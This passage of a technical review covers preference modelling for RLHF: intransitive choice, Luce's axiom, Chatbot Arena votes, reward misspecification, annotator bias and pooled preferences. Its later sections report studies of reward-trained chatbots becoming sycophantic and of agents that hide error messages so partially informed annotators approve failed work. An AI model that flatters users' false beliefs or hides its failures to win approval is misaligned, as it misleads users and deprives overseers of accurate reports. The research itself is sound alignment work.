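The best-known evidence of intransitive choice comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles. The prizes in his five gambles fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky showed the chances as shaded areas on a disc, so those of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most likely to be intransitive, and had them choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One participant took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. A Boltzmann model multiplies the odds from each neighbouring pair, so it predicts more than 99% for the extremes.

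Tversky concluded that most of the eight participants were systematically intransitive. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of them.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made a more basic objection in 2011. A person might have a perfectly transitive order at every moment but not always the same one. If she is equally likely to hold the orders abc, bca and cab, she picks a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each. Such mixtures have to satisfy a different condition,

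P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1,

and the same for every other arrangement of the three options. A cycle with 60% majorities satisfies it (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8), while one with 70% majorities does not (1.1). They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and ran a version of the experiment with 18 new participants. Most of the data were consistent with mixtures of transitive orders. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum replied that their analysis treats a person's repeated choices as independent, which people's answers often are not.

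This dispute matters less for the Boltzmann model than it may seem. The cycle is compatible with transitive preferences if choices come from a mixture of preference orders, but a single reward still cannot reproduce it.

Evidence from longer menus counts more directly against Luce's axiom. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Tversky, 36% of people chose an elegant pen over $6 in cash. When the menu also had a plainly worse pen, 46% chose the elegant pen, 52% the cash and 2% the worse pen. This is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the better option it resembles. It contradicts every random utility model as well as Luce's axiom. With about a hundred people in each group, the shift in odds between the elegant pen and the cash is only about 1.6 standard errors, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

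Their camera experiment gave a clearer result. People split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was also offered, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the $170 one. Luce's axiom requires the two cheaper cameras to remain equally popular, and the result differs from that prediction by about three standard errors.

Later work found limits to the attraction effect. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when experimenters described options by a few numbers, and much less when people saw pictures or experienced the options. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Chatbot replies aren't described by a few numbers, so the pen result may not carry over to them.

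Tversky's 1972 experiments on similarity seem more relevant. He compared choices from pairs with choices from menus of three options, two of which were alike. Luce's axiom did well when people judged which square had the most dots, but it failed when they chose among college applicants or gambles. In those cases, the third option took choices mainly from the one it resembled. The experiments had only eight participants.

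Testing the axiom in general takes far more data than looking for one known effect. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved that the number of choices needed to detect the worst-case violation grows at least as fast as the square root of d, the total size of all the menus tested. With 30 options, the square root of d is about 127,000 if every possible menu is tested and about 30 if only pairs are. They also report that the standard tests in economics often reject data that satisfy the axiom and accept data that don't. One way to avoid these problems is to test the axiom against a model that allows only a limited set of context effects. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander did this in 2019 with data on thousands of trips to work and to the shops by San Francisco residents, and their model fitted significantly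 better than Luce's.

### Human votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena has the largest public record of people comparing model outputs. Visitors see two anonymous chatbots' answers to their own question and vote for one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* analysed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 chatbots. For each kind of relationship between two chatbots, the paper adds a parameter that multiplies the log-odds predicted from their scores. Under the Boltzmann model, every multiplier is 1. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%.

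| Relationship | 2023–24 votes, ties dropped | Same votes, ties as half wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their records against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the older votes is 177.6 on three degrees of freedom, or 104 after a correction for extra variation in the votes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The newer release has a thirteenth of the votes and gives weaker evidence (p = 0.004). The effect persisted when the analysis allowed scores to change weekly or to differ between 20 topics. In the newer release, similarity of wording predicted the effect better than similarity of meaning did.

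Two other analyses of chatbot votes also reject a single score. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found more cyclic structure in 15,001 Arena votes on 32 chatbots than sampling noise would produce. Xing attributes this structure to limited attention. People may split evenly over two replies because the replies are equally good or because the flaw in one is hard to spot, and the Boltzmann model treats both cases as a small reward gap. But if limited attention were the main cause, near-copies should produce less decisive votes, and in the Arena data they produce more decisive ones. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, found that Thurstone's normal curve fitted votes among the nine leading chatbots, but votes among 21 chatbots deviated from it significantly.

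All of this work compares chatbots rather than individual replies. A chatbot's win rate is an average over many questions and voters, and such averages can violate the Boltzmann model even if every voter follows it on every question. A reward model scores replies to one prompt, and no published dataset of human judgements seems to have enough repeated votes on three replies to the same prompt to test the Boltzmann model there. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. It is therefore unknown whether human votes on replies to a single prompt satisfy the model.

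### Language models as choosers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, so tests of language models are far more thorough than tests of people, but they provide evidence only about automated judges.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare items within four sets: 50 jokes, 50 potential victims in moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model judged every pair within a set under four wordings of the prompt and in both orders.

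Their null model covers the broad class of random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors. In these models, the probability of choosing i over j rises with the difference between their scores. To avoid assuming a particular curve, they replaced each item's score with its average win rate against the others. They then fitted the best rising curve for predicting choice probability from the difference in win rate, with the probability fixed at one half when the difference is zero. From this curve they simulated 1,000 datasets with the same numbers of comparisons as the real data, and measured the average violation of strong transitivity in each. They rejected the null model if the violation in the real data exceeded nearly all the simulated ones.

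They rejected it for nearly every combination of model and task, and violations still exceeded the null when they held wording and order fixed. The excess was usually small. On jokes it was between 0.01 and 0.06 in units of probability, depending on the model, and on moral dilemmas it reached 0.09. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one.

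The result does not rule out every random utility model. If errors are correlated, as they probably are for near-copies, strong transitivity can fail without any mixture. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Average win rates are also a good substitute for scores only when the scores are close together. With this many comparisons, a small error in the null model could produce a small but significant excess.

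A coherent chooser's answers can vary, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains. The chooser may make errors around one order or switch between several. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) therefore compares models of both possibilities with an unrestricted model instead of counting cycles. Cycle counts are easy to misread because a judge that follows the Boltzmann model also produces cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements of long answers and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's, but a Boltzmann judge that preferred each answer to the next best 70% of the time would produce them about as often as Gemini did.

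Tests with three options gave mixed results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* gave language-model judges three answers, two of them from related chatbots. The second related chatbot's answer, when added, took votes mostly from the first's, and the log-odds between the original two answers shifted by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). For answers to the same prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

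### Whether the violations matter

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton defend reward models on different grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). They argue that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly, so any increasing function of the true reward is sufficient. Either the Bradley-Terry loss or an ordinary classifier that predicts which replies win can be used to learn this ranking. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

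The argument works well when a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. It does not cover RLHF with a KL penalty, where the gaps between scores matter. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives three replies equal probability, scores of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 rank the replies in the same order but lead to probabilities of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07.

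Misspecification can also change how the fitted reward ranks the options. In an example from Xing, about 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority in each pair agrees with the ranking A, B, C. But if all three pairs get equal numbers of votes, the best-fitting reward puts B above A by about 0.12, because B's large win over C raises B's score. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the goal is to find the option that beats each rival, which is A, or the one with the highest average win rate, which is B (64% against 60% for A).

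A second defence is that real violations are too small to matter. The Arena results support this for rankings. Plain scores made the odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to even, and correcting them barely changed the leaderboard. Errors in comparing near-copies should also do little harm in many cases, since two replies that differ by a synonym are worth almost the same. But the errors are serious when the only difference is a wrong digit in a dose, because a reward model that underrates such differences trains the language model too weakly to get them right.

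### Models that allow cycles

If a single reward cannot represent people's choices, developers can model the probability that one reply beats another and train on that directly. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. It looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent,

max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′),

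usually with a penalty for leaving the reference model. The solution wins at least half the time against any rival when there is no penalty, and it exists even if preferences are cyclic. In Xing's example it always gives A. For a symmetric cycle in which each reply beats the next 70% of the time, it gives each reply a third of the time.

Nash learning needs a preference model, and its predictions can only be as good as that model's. One option is a network that reads both replies together, but comparing K replies then takes about K² evaluations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce this to K by giving each reply a vector instead of a score. With two-dimensional vectors (u, w), the log-odds that reply i beats reply j are

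u_i w_j − w_i u_j.

If every w is 1, this equals u_i − u_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three replies have vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, the log-odds of each reply beating the next around the circle are 0.87, so each beats the next 70% of the time. With more dimensions, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise odds.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs in which the better reply is known, the vector model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains probably don't come from representing cycles, since one correct score per reply would get every pair right. On four datasets built to be cyclic, the vector model scored 100%, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. Those cycles are artificial, since they come from an AI judge's ratings on a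 criterion that changes from pair to pair, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness.

Chatbots trained with the vector model won more often on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark than those trained with a Bradley-Terry reward, but they also wrote longer replies. In the last round of training with the 8-billion-parameter preference model and the paper's own training method, the vector model's win rate was 41.5%, against 38.6% for Bradley-Terry. After adjustment for length, the vector model's win rate was lower, at 39.0% against 40.4%.

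Human votes have so far given little reason to choose general preference models for prediction. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that they predicted held-out votes in the Arena data almost no better than plain scores. A correction for related chatbots, with four to six parameters, did better, mostly because it modelled ties.

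## Allowing for systematic human error

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, but people also make mistakes in a consistent direction. For example, an annotator may favor replies that flatter the user or use familiar wording (typicality bias). Collecting more votes averages out the random mistakes but does not remove these biases.

### Errors with a direction

Suppose a correct reply has a reward 1 higher than a flattering one, but flattery adds 1.5 to the log-odds that an annotator picks the flattering reply. At λ = 1, the log-odds of picking the correct reply are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it gets 38% of the votes. A reward model fitted to these votes gives the flattering reply a reward 0.5 higher than the correct one. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the trained chatbot produces the flattering reply about 148 times as often as the correct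 one.

More generally, if each reply y has its own bias δ(y), the fitted score is λ r(y) + δ(y), plus a constant. Tests of Luce's axiom cannot reveal this bias, just as they cannot reveal a lean towards longer replies, so a researcher needs information from outside the votes to detect it.

Questions with known answers are one source. If correct replies to some kind of question keep losing, noise cannot be the only cause.

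A smaller bias may leave the correct reply ahead and so look like a low λ. To check for bias, the researcher can vary the suspected cause while keeping the replies the same. In the example, she could show both replies to two groups of annotators, one of which sees the user suggest the correct answer and the other the wrong one. If 92% of the first group and 38% of the second pick the correct reply, the log-odds are about 2.5 and −0.5. Their average, 1, is the reward gap, and half their difference, 1.5, is the bias. This calculation assumes that the user's opinion should not affect which reply is better. The researcher cannot confirm that from the votes, because an annotator might sincerely value agreement.

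### Separating a reward from a theory of mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer can never infer an assumption of this kind from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly has to find a pair with p(R) = π. Every possible reward belongs to some such pair, because one available planner outputs π whatever the reward.

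The obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They find three useless explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- She is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.
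- She values doing anything else, and her planner always picks the worst option.

In the proof, a program for any pair that fits can produce π with a few extra lines that apply p to R, so no such pair is much simpler than π. Each of the three explanations can also be built from π with a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. A realistic account of human bias probably needs a much longer program, because an accurate planner has to reproduce the details of that bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

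Behaviour also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does a pair with reward −R and a planner that reverses its input before applying p. The two pairs have about the same complexity. In the Boltzmann model, changing the sign of both λ and r leaves the behaviour unchanged, since λr = (−λ)(−r). Someone who likes good replies and tends to pick them behaves exactly like someone who likes bad replies and tends to choose against her own wishes. Researchers exclude the second reading by requiring λ to be at least zero, the kind of requirement Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

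The first result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and in a contrived language the realistic pair could have the shortest program of all. The result also relies on a conjecture about the complexity of realistic pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The result about signs does not need this conjecture and is much harder to avoid.

The choice between reward functions matters even when they predict a person's behaviour equally well. An assistant that maximises R and one that maximises −R would do opposite things, even if both predicted the person perfectly. Scientists also often face theories that no data can separate, but the choice between those can be unimportant in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, considers two physical theories with identical predictions and points out that either will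 do.

Another reply is to ask people which of their choices were mistakes. This helps a great deal in practice, but their answers are also behaviour, so a researcher who uses them has to assume that people usually describe their mistakes honestly and correctly.

Modest assumptions may be enough to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn a simulated person's planner from data, assuming either that the person was close to rational or that the reward was known for some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method required an approximate planner, and the loss from the approximation outweighed the gain. For RLHF, questions with known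 answers can serve as the tasks with known rewards, but the researcher then has to assume that annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### How far a wrong model misleads

Even with a sensible assumption about mistakes, the model of the annotator will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in such a model are harmless. They suppose that a person with true reward R* produces behaviour g(R*), while the researcher believes the rule linking reward to behaviour is f. With unlimited data, the researcher finds a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R̂ leads to the same conclusions as R*.

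The weaker of their two standards requires only that R̂ and R* have the same optimal policies. If f is the Boltzmann model, this holds exactly when the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The stricter standard requires that R̂ and R* rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. This holds only if the person is Boltzmann, though possibly with a different λ.

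| How the person really behaves | Same optimal policy? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, with a different λ | Yes | Yes |
| Some other kind of noise, with the best option still likeliest | Yes | Not in general |
| A bias makes a worse option likeliest | No | No |
| Boltzmann, but with a different discount for delay | Not in general | Not in general |

To see how the standards differ, suppose three replies have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and a person picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The Boltzmann model with λ = 1 gives fitted rewards of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, which correctly rank the first reply highest. Now compare a chatbot that always gives the second reply with one that gives the first 49% of the time and the third 51% of the time. Their true average rewards are 1 and 0.98, but their fitted averages are −1.20 and −1.16, so the fitted reward ranks the wrong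 chatbot higher.

Neither standard is enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the trained policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and on λ/β. The theorem also concerns choices from the whole menu. When people vote on pairs instead, a Bradley-Terry reward can rank the wrong reply highest even if the best reply beats every other reply, as in Xing's example.

The last row of the table concerns planning over time. Suppose someone is indifferent between a biscuit now and a cake in an hour, and waiting an hour halves the value of anything to her. The cake is then worth two biscuits, but a researcher who assumes that waiting reduces value by only 10% concludes that it is worth 1.11. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual models are not robust to this kind of error, although they expect a nearly correct discount to give nearly correct results. A single reply involves no such delay, so the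 result matters mainly for long conversations and tasks with many steps.

These theorems classify errors as harmless or not, but don't measure their size. In 2022 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that tiny changes in behaviour, if chosen maliciously, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-likelihood always curves downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward varies.

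For a single pair, the curvature with respect to the reward gap d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 when votes split evenly and about 0.01 when they split 99 to 1. Raising a choice probability from 0.50 to 0.509 therefore changes the inferred gap by 0.04, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by 2.3. Ruling out nearly unanimous preferences gives a researcher a useful bound, but a researcher who can't do so should distrust the largest gaps.

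Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measured the ordinary distance between reward functions. By that measure, a reward can be far from 100 times itself, though both lead to the same decisions, and a very small reward is close to its negative, though the two rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the earlier bounds assume a unique best-fitting reward, which reward learning rarely has. They use a distance based on how rewards rank policies and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

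A small bias that reverses a ranking often does little harm. If 50.5% of people prefer a to b, a bias that moves the share to 49.5% reverses the ranking, but a and b are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one loses little value. A small bias is serious when it recurs across many comparisons or when a low β magnifies it.

### How a bias becomes sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace one bias from people's votes to the chatbot trained on those votes. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed.

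For one prompt, let w be the probability that the reference model agrees with the false belief. Training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(s/β), where s is its fitted score, and then normalises. Let m₁ be the reference model's average of this factor over agreeing replies, and m₀ its average over replies that correct the user. After training, the probability of agreement is

w m₁ / (w m₁ + (1 − w) m₀).

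Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, w is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

Training favors the group of replies with the higher average score when β is large, but the group with the highest-scoring individual replies when β is small. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. The agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 51% at β = 10 but falls to 15% at β = 1, because training then shifts much more probability to the corrections that score 5.

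Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic B to connect the scores to the annotators. B is the average log-odds that annotators pick an agreeing reply over a correcting one, when both are drawn from the reference model. If annotators follow the Boltzmann model, B equals the average score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting replies.

B can be negative even when agreeing replies win most of the votes. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of the votes, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so their average score is lower than that of corrections.

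For evidence, they used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark in which users suggest wrong answers or challenge the chatbot with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. This share was similar for reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

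They then had a different language model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the second step of the mechanism, in which the scores affect behaviour. The first step, in which annotators' choices affect the scores, rests on theory, because the experiments did not measure those choices on these prompts.

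The 30% to 40% figure may also be too high. Replies written under instructions to agree may sound warmer or more confident, and reward models may give that style higher scores. One prompt is "What is your favorite color?" with blue as the suggested answer, which is not a false belief.

If annotators do favour agreement, it may be because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. If so, having someone else judge them would help with shared mistakes, but not with a general preference for supportive answers.

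### A reward that points the other way

The link between B and the fitted reward can fail when people do not follow the Boltzmann model. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four replies. Replies a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The reference model assigns a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the four pairs used to compute B.

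| Pair | Weight in B | Share picking the agreeing reply | Log-odds | Share under the best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 0.125 | 0.414 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| a against d | 0.042 | 0.126 | −1.94 | 0.50 |
| b against c | 0.625 | 0.356 | −0.59 | 0.47 |
| b against d | 0.208 | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.58 |

In the remaining pairs, b narrowly beats a, and d beats c 94% of the time. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.316, so B indicates a bias towards agreement. But the best-fitting scores are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, so agreeing replies score about 0.066 lower on average than corrections.

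The votes contain a cycle, in which b beats d, d beats c, and c beats b, so the fit cannot give b a large lead over d without making worse errors elsewhere. It predicts 58% for that pair instead of 98%, while B counts the full log-odds of 3.89.

The best fit does make each reply's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. When we sum over a and b, comparisons between the two cancel, so the predicted share of mixed votes for agreement must also be correct. Because that share is 48%, slightly under half, the fitted reward leans towards correction.

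Someone who calculated only B would expect training to increase sycophancy. At β = 0.1, training on the fitted scores instead reduces agreement, by luck, from 60% to 33%. If the labels are swapped so that c and d are the agreeing replies, B shows a bias towards correction, but training does harm by raising agreement from 40% to 67%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign of B is reliable when B is large compared with the error of the fit. The average score gap is at least

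B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted shares for mixed pairs, and every actual and predicted share for those pairs lies between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the subtracted term is 8.8 and the bound gives no useful information. Researchers who have repeated votes should report ε alongside B.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing reply when m₁ exceeds m₀. This keeps agreement at the reference model's level and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and it does not remove sycophancy that the reference model already has. They did not test it in training.

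### Repairs for particular mistakes

Other repairs change the model of the person. Each one requires the researcher to supply some information that the choices do not contain.

| Repair | Mistake it addresses | What the researcher has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| λ that varies with the comparison | Some votes reflect a known bias | A judge that recognises biased votes |
| Correction for similar options | Copies attract too many choices | A measure of similarity |
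| Distribution over policies | One person repeats the same mistake | The reward, and a typical level of skill |
| Model of the judge's beliefs | The judge sees only part of what happened | What the judge sees and infers |
| Model of a learner | Early choices are worse than later ones | How fast the person learns |

Horter and colleagues lower λ for votes that look biased. In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read about an outspoken, politically active woman. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias. Horter and colleagues then set λ = σ(k(θ − D)) for that vote, tuning k and θ on validation data.

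They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, with simulated votes that favoured the biased answer three to one. The resulting language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed λ. The gain over a fixed λ depended on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and at most one point for the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

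In this method λ depends on which answer the person chose, so the formula no longer describes choice probabilities. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2, with λ = 0.9 for votes in its favour and 0.1 for votes against it. The two "probabilities" are then 0.86 and 0.45, which add up to 1.31. The method is better understood as giving less weight to votes that the judge rates as unreliable. With three biased votes for each correct one, those values of λ put the correct answer ahead by about 1.7, while a fixed λ of 1 puts it behind by 1.1. Overruling the majority in this way is desirable for the Linda problem but harder to defend for matters of taste, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge had the direction backwards, which is another instance of the sign problem.

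Andreea Bobu and colleagues addressed the problem of similar options in 2020, for robots that learn from people's movements. Their model divides each option's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the available options, including itself. Two identical copies then share the probability of one option, which answers the near-copy objection. The model explained people's choices in a user study better than the Boltzmann model did, and it improved a robot arm's learning from demonstrations. However, the correction makes no difference to ordinary preference data, where people choose between two replies, because both replies have the same total similarity and the correction cancels.

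In 2022, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a model of repeated mistakes. The standard model draws a separate error for each action, so someone who takes a bad route today is no more likely to take it tomorrow. Their model draws a whole policy π once, with probability proportional to exp(λJ(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. An observer who sees a few actions can then infer the person's habits and predict that they will continue. In a two-player cooking game, this model predicted human behaviour about as well as one trained to imitate recorded players, with far less data. The method assumes the reward is known, so it is more useful for predicting what people will do than for inferring what they want. It also does not account for a bias that most people share, because it assigns higher probability to policies with higher expected reward.

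In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues studied annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. Their annotator follows the Boltzmann formula, but uses the reward she expects given what she saw. For example, an agent that installs software can gain approval by hiding its error messages. If the annotator believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success, and success is worth 1 and failure 0, she values the attempt at 0.9 even if the installation failed. Lang and colleagues prove that under some conditions standard RLHF produces policies that hide failures or spend effort on looking good. A researcher who knows what annotators see and believe can sometimes recover the true reward up to a constant. In other cases, several rewards fit the feedback equally well, so collecting more feedback does not help.

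*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If we know only that a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, we can learn her favourite option and nothing more. For example, someone who always orders the same dish may like it far more than the others or may like all the dishes equally.

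A learner who keeps making Boltzmann errors reveals more about the rewards. Suppose she chooses by her current estimate of the rewards, and her estimation errors over T choices add up to at most order √T. An observer can estimate the rewards by applying the fixed-menu formula to her past choices, and the observer's average error then also shrinks as about 1/√T, ignoring logarithms. The bound on the observer's error divides by the smallest choice probability and applies only after she has tried every option, so it suits a short menu of film genres but not free text. The results are theoretical and assume λ is known.

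### Whether there is a reward to recover

All these repairs assume that a stable reward lies behind the mistakes. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people often construct preferences when asked, by weighing values and reasons that depend on the situation. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone choosing between a comforting reply and a blunt one may care about both kindness and honesty but have no fixed way to trade one against the other. Her choice then depends on which of the two she has in mind when asked, and neither answer is an error. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected would agree on.

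The objection applies more strongly to treating r as a measure of how much someone values a reply than to using the model to summarise judgements on a limited task. Developers who adopt a standard for a good assistant still have to find out whether particular replies meet it, usually by asking people. If annotators apply a written standard, r can represent how well a reply meets it, and λ how consistently they apply it. The Boltzmann model then describes a measurement process, and directional errors are departures from the standard that experts can check.

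This defence holds only if annotators give similar answers when irrelevant details change. A developer can test this by asking the same people the question again with a different framing, then showing them any contradictions. If they recognise one answer as a mistake, she can correct for that error. If they stand by both, she needs to specify the context or revise the standard, because changing λ will not settle which answer to use.

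## Combining the choices of many people

Preference datasets usually pool votes from many people without recording who cast them, and developers fit one reward to the pool as if it came from one person. This can go wrong even when every annotator follows the Boltzmann model exactly and has no bias, because the pooled choices of several such people generally don't follow a Boltzmann model with any single reward.

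### A mixture of Boltzmann choosers

Suppose 60% of people value reply a over reply b by 2, the other 40% value b over a by 5, and everyone has λ = 1. The first group picks a 88% of the time and the second group picks it 0.7% of the time, so a wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531

of the comparisons. The fitted reward therefore puts a ahead by log(0.531/0.469), or 0.12. The average reward points the other way, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8 puts b ahead by 0.8. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives the two replies equal probability, the trained chatbot produces a 78% of the time.

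The minority loses because the logistic curve flattens out as the reward gap between two options grows. With a gap of 2, a person votes for her favourite 88% of the time, and a gap of 5 raises that only to 99%.

With only two replies, some reward always fits the pooled votes. If we add a compromise reply c that everyone values exactly halfway between a and b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.53. Nobody in this population has cyclic preferences, but the pooled votes form a cycle, so no single reward fits them. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting reward is almost the same for all three replies, although their average rewards are 1.2 for a, 1.6 for c and 2 for b.

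Pooled choices can violate the Boltzmann model even when everyone has the same reward. Suppose half the annotators have λ = 2 and the other half click at random. A reply with a reward lead of 1 wins 69% of votes. Under the chain rule for odds, a reply with a lead of 2 should then win 83%, but it wins only 74%.

The combined choices of a population can follow a Boltzmann distribution. They do in McFadden's version of random utility, where people's tastes vary independently from option to option with a Gumbel distribution. Tastes that come in clusters aren't independent, because if you know that someone dislikes one option, you can infer a lot about how she feels about another.

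### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who compare cups of coffee at random temperatures on a scale from −10 to 10. One likes iced coffee, at about −2.5, and casts 40% of the votes. The other likes hot coffee, at about 2.5, and casts 60%. Each annotator's choices follow Luce's axiom, but the dataset doesn't record which annotator cast each vote. The model fitted to all the votes favors lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

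This happens because each annotator would rather have a lukewarm cup than the other's favourite, so a cup at temperature 0 wins about 43% of votes against hot coffee and 60% against iced coffee. A single person whose implicit preference distribution had both peaks, with the same weights, would pick the lukewarm cup about 4% of the time against hot coffee and 2% against iced. Averaging two people's choice probabilities differs from averaging their preference distributions, and a single reward can represent only the second average.

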